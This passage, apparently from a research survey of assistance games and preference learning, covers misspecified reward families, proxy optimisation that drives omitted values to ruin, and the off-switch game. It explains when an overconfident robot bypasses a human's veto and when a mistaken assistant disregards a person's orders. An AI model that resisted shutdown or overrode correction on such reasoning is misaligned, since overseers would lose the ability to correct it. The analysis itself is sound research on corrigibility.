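The two papers report different results on PRISM, the largest test on real people. Bose and colleagues' method beat the shared model by ten percentage points using about four choices per person. When Lee and colleagues reran the same method, it scored 59.7%, slightly below their shared model. They used a smaller language model, a different selection of people, and pairs made of each person's highest- and lowest-scored answers. Any of these might explain the difference, but a harder test probably doesn't, because the shared model did about equally well in both papers. Lee and colleagues' own method beat their shared model by 1.4 points. Using a language model 13 times as large raised that method's accuracy on new people by less than a point.

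Knowing the individual improves predictions for real people by one to ten points, depending on the experiment. The scores above 90% are for simulated users whose preferences are weighted mixtures of ten reward models, so eight components describe them well, as expected.

### Simple preferences or narrow data

A small number of components can perform best in these tests even if people care about many things, because each additional component adds a weight that the system has to estimate for every new person. Shenfeld and colleagues found that gains levelled off at six components with 40 choices per person, and they note that using more components requires more data. The best number therefore depends partly on how much data each person provides. In their study, it also depends on how a language model impersonated the participants, since its impersonations may vary in fewer ways than the participants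 do. The best number also need not match the number of things people care about. In a simulation by Barreto and colleagues, 32 learned features worked well for raters who had exactly 13 likes and dislikes.

A component can also combine separate preferences that happen to occur together. If most people who like short answers also like informal ones, a single component can predict both preferences. It will fail for a lawyer who wants short, formal answers, but that failure will barely affect the results of a test that includes few such lawyers.

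The answers people compare limit what anyone can learn from their choices. If both answers in a pair score the same on component j, then φⱼ(x, y₁) − φⱼ(x, y₂) is zero, and the person's weight wⱼ drops out of the formula for her choice. Her choices on such pairs would look the same even if she cared about that component more than anything else. The robot that watched someone store boxes downstairs had the same difficulty learning about the upstairs shelves.

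Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found this problem in practice in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, each person chose between a language model's default answer and three answers the researchers had prepared, two of which expressed opposite values. They analysed the results along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. But almost all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

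Preference datasets usually contain answers sampled from such models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a prompt, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Standard training methods could not reliably learn preferences along the two dimensions from PRISM's answers, but every method improved when the researchers replaced those answers with more varied ones.

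The small number of components found in PRISM is therefore little evidence of how many are needed to describe people's preferences. Those preferences may still be simple. The survey's two dimensions summarize a great deal of variation in values, and perhaps a dozen more would be enough for most conversations. Answers that barely differ on the first two dimensions can't show whether that is true.

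Better data would have to include more people as well as more varied answers. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error in training and its error across the whole population. With m raters and n choices from each, the main term is proportional to

√((A/n + B) / m),

where A is how much the error varies within one rater's choices and B is how much it varies between raters. Extra choices from the same raters reduce only A/n. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is smallest when every choice comes from a newly sampled rater. This helps with learning the shared features, though the system still needs several choices from each new person to estimate her weights.

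Researchers also can't easily tell how much of the remaining error comes from missing components. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict how people rate personalised answers and reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Stronger language models used as judges did about as well, but even trained human annotators agreed only moderately with each other. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs two generally good answers, one that follows the user's own criteria and one that violates them. The best existing reward model picked the right one 76% of the time. Vague preferences can't explain its errors, because the criteria are explicit. To find out how much they explain in ordinary choices, researchers would have to ask the same person to judge the same pair again. A model with 62% accuracy would have little left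 to learn if she agreed with herself 65% of the time, but a great deal if she agreed 95% of the time.

Even a model that passed such a test would cover only a small part of what an assistant might affect. These experiments all measure which of two texts a person prefers, so they don't show how someone weighs her privacy against her time when an assistant acts on her behalf.

### What a reward model learns when a parameter is missing

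Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a reward model lacks information, which they call hidden context (z), that affects people's choices. A person's utility for option a is u(a, z), but the reward model receives only a, so it has to give each option a single score for all values of z. The hidden context may be who is choosing, so it matters for models that pool many people's judgements. It may also be something that changes for one person, such as the day of the week or the standard she has in mind.

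Their main theorem shows that a reward model fitted to pairwise choices in the usual way ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by the average probability that people choose it over the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to assign any score to any option.

Fitting one reward model to comparisons pooled from many users can produce a ranking that most of them reject. Suppose 55% of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A only 45% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 72.5%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although a majority prefers A. If C were not among the options, A would come first. So the learned reward depends on which other answers the developers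 included.

The count also ignores how much people care. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the students are high-income. Information about the grant is worth 10 to each low-income student and nothing to the others, while some alternative advice is worth 1 to each high-income student and nothing to the rest. The grant information is worth more on average (2 versus 0.8), but 80% of the choices favour the alternative, so the model learns to prefer it.

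More data would not help. If the grant information were worth 3 to low-income students instead of 10, its average value would be 0.6 and the alternative would be better on average, but every student would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. The reward model does rank options by average utility when the hidden context acts as random noise that is independent across options, follows the same distribution for each, and meets a mild condition. Careless clicking may fit this description, but income in the admissions example doesn't, because it affects one answer far more than another.

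The result helps explain what a known reward form contributes. An assistant whose θ includes family income can assign a 20% probability to a student being poor, then either calculate that mentioning the grant is worth more on average or ask the student. The calculation relies on the 10 and the 1, which the designer supplied and the comparisons don't contain, so the assistant may be confidently wrong if those numbers are wrong. If the designer leaves income out, the assistant has to give rich and poor students the same reward function. The theorem covers only reward models fitted to pairwise choices, so it doesn't establish exactly what an assistant without income in θ would infer from other kinds of behaviour.

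Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested their account on a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. They then tested the reward model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
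|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores and caution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a distribution of possible scores for each answer, then judges the answer by a score near the bottom of that distribution. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful has a wide distribution, so this score is low. Judging answers this way reduced the jailbreak rate by nearly half compared with the ordinary combined model, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The method needs no label for the hidden context, but it can only reveal that something is missing, not identify what it is.

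### When there is no fixed θ

So far the trouble has been that θ is too small or that the data can't reveal it. A deeper objection is that people may have no fixed θ.

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If each gamble had a fixed value to them, they should have put the higher price on the one they chose. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the form of the question affects the result.

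A designer can reconcile these answers with a fixed θ by treating either the choices or the prices as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the designer can't tell from the answers alone which are mistaken. In this case, there may also be no true preference to find.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to conversations with AI systems, arguing that these interactions help form the preferences they seem to reveal. It also describes preferences as layered, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, with no obvious rule for which layer should count. An assistant that satisfies whatever people say they want might be respecting them or might have shaped their wants to suit itself, and measuring preference satisfaction can't distinguish the two cases.

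The standard assistance game defines θ, the parameters of a person's reward function, as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption. Its model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, still has a family of reward functions R_θ, but a person's θ can change over time and the AI system's actions can influence it. The same event can then be good under her current reward function and bad under the one she will have next month, so the designer has to decide which one to maximise.

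Suppose a reader values a day of serious news at 1 and a day of gossip at 0. After two days of nothing but gossip, she would value gossip at 3 a day and serious news at 0. Ten days of serious news are worth 10 by her original tastes. Ten days of gossip are worth 0 by those tastes, but 24 if each day is judged by her tastes on that day. An assistant that maximises the day-by-day total will therefore change her tastes. Judging everything by her original tastes prevents this, but the same rule would count against piano lessons for someone who doesn't enjoy them now and would come to love them.

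*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight plausible objectives for such cases. Each either may allow undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. The comparison leaves open whether another objective would do better.

A defender of fixed parameters could treat the reader's tastes as part of the state and let θ describe which tastes she would like to have. This makes θ constant again and lets the assistant learn that she would hate to become a gossip reader. But the reward family would then have to cover her possible future selves. Many people have no settled view about who they want to become, and any view they do have could change too.

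*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things but not what an AI system should ultimately serve. An assistance game can accommodate part of this argument. θ could describe a person's values instead of listing their preferences, and the assistant could treat the person's choices as evidence about those values.

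Other parts of the argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* are harder to accommodate. The paper argues that researchers should not take expected utility theory for granted, whereas an assistance game is built on maximising expected reward. It also distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A teacher may think one essay is better and still prefer that her student hand in the other, because he wrote it himself. If she ranks the essays without saying which judgement she is making, the kind of judgement becomes hidden context. A parameter for it would help, but the paper also argues that AI systems should reason about whether a preference is justified, and a fixed formula for reward has no obvious place for that.

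### Values described in a person's own concepts

Even perfectly stable preferences could be hard to describe, because what a person values is defined in terms of her own model of the world. John Wentworth called this the pointers problem in a 2020 essay. A woman who wants her brother to be happy cares about his happiness, not his smile or her belief that he is happy. His happiness is a variable in her model of the world, which she infers from what she sees but never observes directly.

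The formula R = θ·φ(s) requires someone to provide a feature that measures the brother's happiness. Even if s recorded the position of every atom in his body, and so presumably contained the facts about his happiness, the designer would still need a function φ that picks them out. Learning how much weight the woman gives to his happiness is easy compared with specifying that function.

Her concepts may also fail to match anything in the assistant's model. Suppose she wants to honour the spirits of her ancestors, and there are no spirits. Then nothing in the world exactly matches what she wants. The assistant might serve her by tending the graves, protecting the family's traditions, or helping her feel at peace. These could conflict, and even a value of θ that described her wish perfectly would not determine which to pursue.

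The learned features in language-model experiments offer a partial answer, since a network trained on a lot of human writing may already represent something like happiness. But those networks learn which answers people prefer, and people can prefer an answer that sounds caring even if it doesn't help the brother. Training could reward a feature for tracking his happiness only if people's choices depended on how he actually fares.

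### One task at a time

Supporters of assistance games can reply that θ is meant to describe only the goal of the current task, like the recipe in ChefWorld, rather than a whole person. This removes much of the difficulty. People are less likely to change their basic values while cooking a meal than over several years. Within a narrow range of outcomes, a weighted sum can also closely approximate preferences that aren't additive in general, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. For example, once the wine drinker has ordered the steak, his preferences fit a weighted sum.

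A small set of parameters works best when the assistant can affect only a few things. For an assistant that buys train tickets from a timetable, the reward can depend on just the price, the departure time, the number of changes and perhaps the seat. If the assistant can also use its user's email and calendar, it could get her a cheaper ticket by moving a doctor's appointment. She still wants only a train ticket, but the reward now has to cover her health, her appointments and her relations with other people, because the assistant could treat anything left out as worthless. The number of parameters needed depends on what the assistant can change, which for a capable assistant may be far more than the task seems to involve.

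Some tasks also have no definite goal at the start. Someone who asks for help with a wedding speech may discover what she wants to say only by rejecting three drafts, and the assistant's suggestions help to shape what she wants. A general-purpose assistant would need a Θ that covers the possible goals of speeches, train journeys and everything else its users might request, and a prior over all of them. Even if each task needs only a few parameters, the full set of tasks would need many unless they share enough structure for the assistant to reuse what it has learned. The experiments with shared components are an early test of such sharing for the style of written answers, and their results on real people are still inconsistent.

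## What goes wrong when the true reward lies outside the assumed family?

Suppose the woman who uses the office-supplies robot has θ = ⅙, so a staple is worth five times as much to her as a paperclip, but she also dislikes waste. A run of 90 identical items leaves scrap wire, which reduces her reward by 40 units. Mixed runs and making things by hand leave no scrap. No value of θ reproduces these preferences, so the reward family is misspecified.

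She makes two staples by hand, and the robot estimates θ at ⅙, which happens to be exactly right.

| The robot makes | Value it expects | Cost of scrap | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 90) | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| (50, 50) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| (90, 0) | 15 | 40 | −25 |

The robot makes ninety staples and expects a reward of 75. She gets 35, when a mixed run would have given her 50.

Watching her work by hand for longer won't reveal the mistake. Handwork leaves no scrap, so she would make the same choices if she didn't mind waste at all, or if the scrap lowered her reward by 4,000 units instead of 40. Her demonstrations therefore give no upper limit on how bad the robot's next run could be.

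If she foresees what the robot will do, she can get her mixed run by pretending to like paperclips more than she does. Making one of each lowers her reward by ⅔ of a unit on her own turn and raises it by 15 on the robot's. The robot then makes the mixed run she wants, but its estimate of θ is now around ½.

### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

A false belief like this does harm once the robot uses it for something else. Suppose she stops making things by hand and orders runs from the robot, asking for (50, 50) every time. The robot starts from a uniform prior and uses the noisily rational model with β = 0.1, so it assumes the probability of each order is proportional to exp(0.1R). It would expect a (50, 50) order 8% of the time at θ = ⅙, compared with 45% at θ = ½. Each such order multiplies the odds of ½ against ⅙ by about six, and ten orders multiply them by more than 50 million.

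In this model, the best-fitting θ is the one that correctly predicts her average surplus of paperclips over staples. That surplus is zero, so the estimate converges on ½. The estimate would still be near ½ if she chose noisily. With β = 0.1 and her true values of 35, 50 and −25, she would order ninety staples 18% of the time and the estimate would settle at about 0.46.

Now the robot gets a new machine that can make either 12 paperclips or 10 staples, without scrap. At θ = ½, the robot values the paperclips at 6 and the staples at 5, so it makes paperclips. To her, the paperclips are worth 2, and the staples would have been worth 8.3. A robot whose only evidence was seeing her make two staples by hand would have chosen the staples.

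Letting the robot estimate β as well doesn't help. With θ = ½ and a very large β, the model predicts a mixed order every time. This fits her orders perfectly, so the robot can't tell from them that it has left something out.

The same thing happens with misspecified models in general. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data that come from another. If P₀(a) is the true probability that the human takes action a, and P_θ(a) is the probability the robot's model gives it, the divergence is

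K(θ) = Σₐ P₀(a) log [P₀(a) / P_θ(a)].

After n independent observations, the logarithm of the posterior odds of θ₁ against θ₂ is roughly

log (prior odds) + n [K(θ₂) − K(θ₁)].

The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of whichever value has the smaller divergence, even if that divergence is large. For a woman who always orders (50, 50), K is 0.79 at θ = ½ and 2.58 at θ = ⅙. The difference, 1.79, is the natural logarithm of the factor of six.

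Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually stays within a set of values that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that even in families with infinitely many parameters, the posterior concentrates around the members with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, and derived how fast this happens.

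Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution.
- The smallest divergence is finite. A model that gives zero probability to something the human actually does has infinite divergence, so this rules out families in which every member does so.
- The prior puts enough probability close to the best-fitting member.
- The family is not too complex for the amount of data.

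The office-supplies robot easily meets the last three, since its family has a single parameter and the noisily rational model gives every order some probability. Larger families need more care. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples in which the prior puts probability on members whose divergence is close to the minimum, but the posterior does not concentrate around the best-fitting member.

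If several members fit equally well, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the true θ is ½ and the woman doesn't mind waste, but the robot allows only ¼ and ¾. By symmetry, both values have the same divergence. With β = 0.1, every order for ninety paperclips multiplies the odds of ¾ by 90, and every order for ninety staples divides them by 90. She orders the two equally often on average, but the gap between the counts tends to widen as the orders add up. The robot will be nearly certain of one value most of the time, but which value that is will keep changing. Berk gives another example in which the posterior never converges.

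A robot that allows the whole range from 0 to 1 avoids this. When people choose noisily from a fixed set of options and the reward is linear in θ, the choice probabilities form an exponential model. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that under mild assumptions the posterior for such a model concentrates on a single point, though that point can still be wrong, as in the paperclip example.

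Of the four conditions, the hardest to meet in an assistance game is that observations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, because the human moves from one situation to another and adapts to the assistant. Ramamoorthi and colleagues make a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but come from different distributions, and they cite a result by Shalizi for dependent ones. When the situations vary, the best-fitting member of a misspecified family can depend heavily on the mixture of situations in the data. The mixture makes no difference if the family is correct, because the true θ fits best in every situation. In the woman's case, ⅙ fits her handwork best and ½ fits her orders best, so the estimate of a robot that sees both depends on how much it sees of each.

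### Trading away what the reward leaves out

The waste example has only three possible runs, so the robot can do only limited damage. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a robot that can keep changing the world as long as doing so improves its score.

In this model, the human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the world can't have more of everything. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. The human gives the robot a proxy utility that stands in for her real one but depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then increases the proxy's value step by step until it reaches the highest possible value, or forever if there is no highest value.

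If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the robot's reward ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it further to increase an attribute that the reward includes.

The main theorem gives conditions under which this becomes ruinous. For any level of utility u, however low, suppose the possible states that give the human at least u form a compact set. This roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. One of those states has the highest proxy score, but the robot can raise the score further by taking something from an omitted attribute and adding to a counted one. The new state must lie outside the set, so the human's utility there is below u. The robot will eventually exceed the best score available inside the set, and from then on her utility stays below u. If the score only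 approaches its upper limit intermittently, her utility still falls below u repeatedly.

The argument requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some utility level u, then some incomplete proxy can be optimised in a way that keeps returning the human's utility to at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to make the sets compact, under some further conditions on how utility and resources add up.

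"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a system that recommends content. The attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16, and the designer tells it to maximise revenue and engagement. If it reduces diversity and well-being equally to do so, the total first rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). But the system keeps reducing them until it reaches about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the total is 14.1, less than it started with.

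In this example, the fall stops there because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources. For an example of unlimited loss, suppose someone has two attributes a and b with a + b ≤ 10, and her utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b). A robot that counts only a moves her from (5, 5), worth about −0.01, to (10, 0), worth about −1, then to (15, −5), worth about −148, and then to (20, −10), worth about −22,000. The first steps do little harm, so a short trial would not reveal the later losses.

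The theorem is about a single fixed proxy, while an assistance game has a family of reward functions. But if every function in the family omits an attribute, so does every average of them, including the one the assistant maximises. Uncertainty about θ therefore doesn't protect against omitting an attribute that no value of θ represents. The comparison is less exact in another respect, because the human in the theorem sets the proxy once and then does nothing. In an assistance game she can keep acting, and the assistant treats her actions as evidence.

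### Three remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider what happens if the robot has to leave every omitted attribute as it found it. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the counted attributes correctly. But in the recommendation example, the system would have to stay at (1, 1, 7, 7), because diversity and well-being are using all the resources it needs. The rule is also hard to enforce, since nobody has listed the attributes the robot must leave alone. Researchers have tried limiting how much the robot changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

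They also let the human update the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of something she values for a tiny gain in the proxy before she can react. The only safe policy is then to switch it off immediately. The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to gain something it counts. She should then have it count the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is how much utility she gains per unit of resources spent on each. Small efficient changes are then guaranteed to help, as long as the robot moves slowly compared with how often she updates the proxy. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity. If the robot draws evenly on the other two, she can stop it at (5, 5, 5, 5).

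Combining the remedies guarantees that the process converges to the best possible state if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex. At each step, the robot counts only the most and least sensitive attributes and leaves the rest unchanged. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), it could first trade diversity for revenue, reaching (5, 1, 5, 7), and then trade well-being for engagement, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5).

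These guarantees require the human to know how much she cares about every attribute in the current state, including those the robot doesn't yet count, and to be able to add any of them to the proxy. In an assistance game, adding an attribute to the proxy would amount to replacing the reward family during play, which the standard definition doesn't allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy.

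### Small errors and large losses

The assistant's loss is limited if the true reward differs from the one it maximises by at most ε for every action in every state. The assistant may overrate its own choice by ε and underrate the best alternative by ε, so it loses at most 2ε per step and at most 2ε/(1 − γ) over a whole game. In the waste example, ε is 40, so the loss on one run could be at most 80, and the actual loss was 15.

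To secure this bound, the family must contain a close match and the assistant must settle on it. But the assistant chooses the member that best predicts what people did, which may not be the one closest to their reward in the next task. On the new machine, θ = ⅙ gave exactly the right values, but the robot had settled on ½ based on evidence from mixed orders.

An error that is small relative to the largest reward can also lead to bad behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can either stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or try for a terminal goal worth a large reward M. The true reward for staying at the instrumental goal is −1 per step, but the mistaken reward function gives M/20, an error of about a twentieth of the largest reward. Reaching the terminal goal commits the agent to a long wait before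 it can try again, so its average reward from trying is below M/20. The agent therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a designer must supply to make a highly capable agent safe. They give a lower bound of the form D/p, where p is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows with the gap between a safe level of reward and the level the agent would reach by pursuing an unrelated goal. In the cases that worry them, both p and the reward from pursuing the unrelated goal are small.

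The size of the bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If the safe level is 0.5, an unrelated goal counts as 0.01 in the formula and p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits. That is just under 300 kilobytes, a small dataset. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their much larger estimate holds only if acceptable outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes an enormous amount of information.

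The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, as with the upstairs and downstairs shelves in the box example. By contrast, if a small reward family is correct, the designer needs very little information. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of the theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups, and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. They argue that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to help enough, but leave other kinds for later work.

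Limiting how hard the agent optimises can make even a poor reward useful. Marklund and colleagues show that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy can improve on the best uninformed behaviour if the agent stays close enough to that behaviour. Their result assumes that the equally good uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The recommendation system would similarly have helped its designer if it had stopped at a total of 20.

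### When the model of the person is wrong

The human model can also be wrong when the reward family is correct. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors the standard human models are robust to when the observer has unlimited data.

The noisily rational model is fairly robust to wrong assumptions about how the person chooses. If the real person takes every available action at least sometimes, and takes the best ones most often in every situation, the observer will learn a reward function under which the right policies are optimal, even if her mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. The observer will get the full ranking of policies right only if its sole error is in β. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors. None of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong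 discount factor or transition rule.

The tolerance for errors in β depends on the observer being able to rescale the reward, because a person with large rewards and a low β behaves exactly like one with small rewards and a high β. But in the office-supplies family, the values of a paperclip and a staple always add up to 1, so the robot can't rescale them. Suppose the woman doesn't mind waste, has θ = ⅙ and chooses among the three runs with β = 0.1, while the robot assumes β = 0.2. She places mixed orders more often than someone with θ = ⅙ and β = 0.2 would, so the robot's estimate of θ settles at about 0.31.

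The 2023 paper counts any difference in the ranking of policies as a failure, so its results don't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate find that if the assumed discount factor or transition rule is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

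These results come from rewards that look identical to the observer. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, a change known as potential shaping, makes no difference to how a person with discount factor γ ranks her policies, because the added terms cancel over time. An observer who assumes γ therefore can't tell whether they are there. If the true discount factor is γ′, however, the terms don't quite cancel. What remains is a constant plus a bonus of

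(γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

each time she enters a state s′. If the two factors are 0.990 and 0.989, and Φ is 10,000 in some state, the learned reward includes an imaginary bonus of 10 for every visit to that state.

Skalse and Abate also show that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. If the observer considers every reward function of some fixed size, no continuous human model can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards, however small the error in the policy. A model is continuous if a small change in reward produces a small change in behaviour, as in the noisily rational model. For example, someone who is nearly indifferent between two shelves may use one 50.1% of the time. If the observer estimates 49.9% instead, it will conclude that she prefers the other.

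That example also shows how the distance can exaggerate the harm. The distance ignores the strength of preferences, so reversing a very weak preference counts as much as reversing a strong one, though it may barely harm her. The guarantees also have to hold in the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break them. Skalse and Abate note that an observer who knows which reward functions are likely can look for a guarantee that covers only those.

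A small reward family can help here because it may exclude the pairs that cause the trouble. For example, the office-supplies family contains no reward with a hidden bonus of 10,000 for being in some state. The 2023 paper points out that in the extreme case where only one transition has any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so getting it wrong may do no harm. Restricting the family doesn't otherwise change that paper's findings much, and both papers assume that the restricted family contains the true reward. Shrinking the family can therefore make the assistant less sensitive to errors in the human model, but it increases the risk that the true reward lies outside the family. A universal family avoids that risk but leaves the assistant more sensitive to those errors.

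### Telling a missing preference from a mistake

If the assumed reward family lacks a feature the person cares about, the robot can mistake her deliberate choices for carelessness. Suppose the robot has observed the handwork of the woman who minds waste for long enough to be certain that θ = ⅙, and then sees her order (50, 50) again and again. In the robot's reward family, that order is worth 50 and the best available order is worth 75. If the robot can adjust only β for her orders, the best fit is about 0.006, which would mean she orders almost at random. The robot will therefore conclude that her orders carry hardly any information about what she wants, even though she chose the best run by her true reward every time.

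A designer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and add a feature the person doesn't care about. Suppose another woman, also with θ = ⅙, doesn't mind waste but orders mixed runs because the order form selects them by default. The designer notices the pattern, adds a feature for scrap and still assumes that she chooses well. The robot then infers that avoiding scrap is worth more than 25 units to her, since otherwise she would have ordered ninety staples. It will keep making mixed runs, and may spend money on a machine that produces less scrap.

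The robot could also be wrong about which options she had, for example if the machine for making ninety staples was broken that week. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who found that errors of this kind can be catastrophic.

All three explanations fit the same orders, so more orders of the same kind can't distinguish between them, but a different choice might. Suppose someone offers her ninety staples from a working machine that leaves no scrap. She will take them if she minds waste, but will still order the mixed run if she always accepts the default. To run this test, someone must first suspect that scrap matters. How an assistant could suspect this from its own model's poor fit is a separate problem.

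Even a well-chosen test doesn't completely settle whether someone objects to waste. A woman who takes the staples when there is no scrap might not mind waste, and might simply make a mistake whenever a run would produce some. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, her behaviour alone can't rule this out.

The two mistakes do different amounts of harm. If the robot mistakes a habit for a dislike of waste, it makes mixed runs for someone who would rather have ninety staples, and she loses 25 units each time. If it mistakes a dislike of waste for a habit, it makes ninety staples against her orders. With scrap at 40 units, she loses 15 each time, but she could lose far more if she minded waste more, and the robot has already decided to disregard her orders.

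## Does an assistant with the wrong reward family still accept correction?

The woman whose robot makes ninety staples against her orders could switch it off, if it lets her. People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, so a misspecified reward family would be much less dangerous if the assistant still accepted correction. The main argument that it would accept correction starts from its uncertainty about θ.

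### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision by a robot whose plan is worth U to a human. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the human is rational, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either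 good or bad. By waiting, the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive, and it gives up nothing to do so.

That incentive depends on the reward family. If every reward in the family makes the plan worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and the veto is worth nothing. Even a 1% chance that she will press the switch by mistake lowers the value of waiting to 9.9, so the robot bypasses her. It does so even if the plan's true value is −1,000 because of something the family omits.

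The robot also has to allow for human error when it is uncertain. Suppose it thinks the plan is good with probability p, which is more than ½, and that she makes the wrong decision with probability e either way. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot waits only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. At p = 0.6 it waits if her error rate is below 40%, but at p = 0.99 the rate must be below 1%. Refusing to defer can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But an overconfident robot will also refuse to defer to a competent adult.

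For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting as

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend closely on U. The second is what the robot would lose if interruptions were random. With a rational human and μ = 2, waiting gains the robot about 3.1 when σ is 10 but less than 0.01 when σ is 1.

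*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In both versions, the robot's beliefs determine whether it defers, even if they are wrong.

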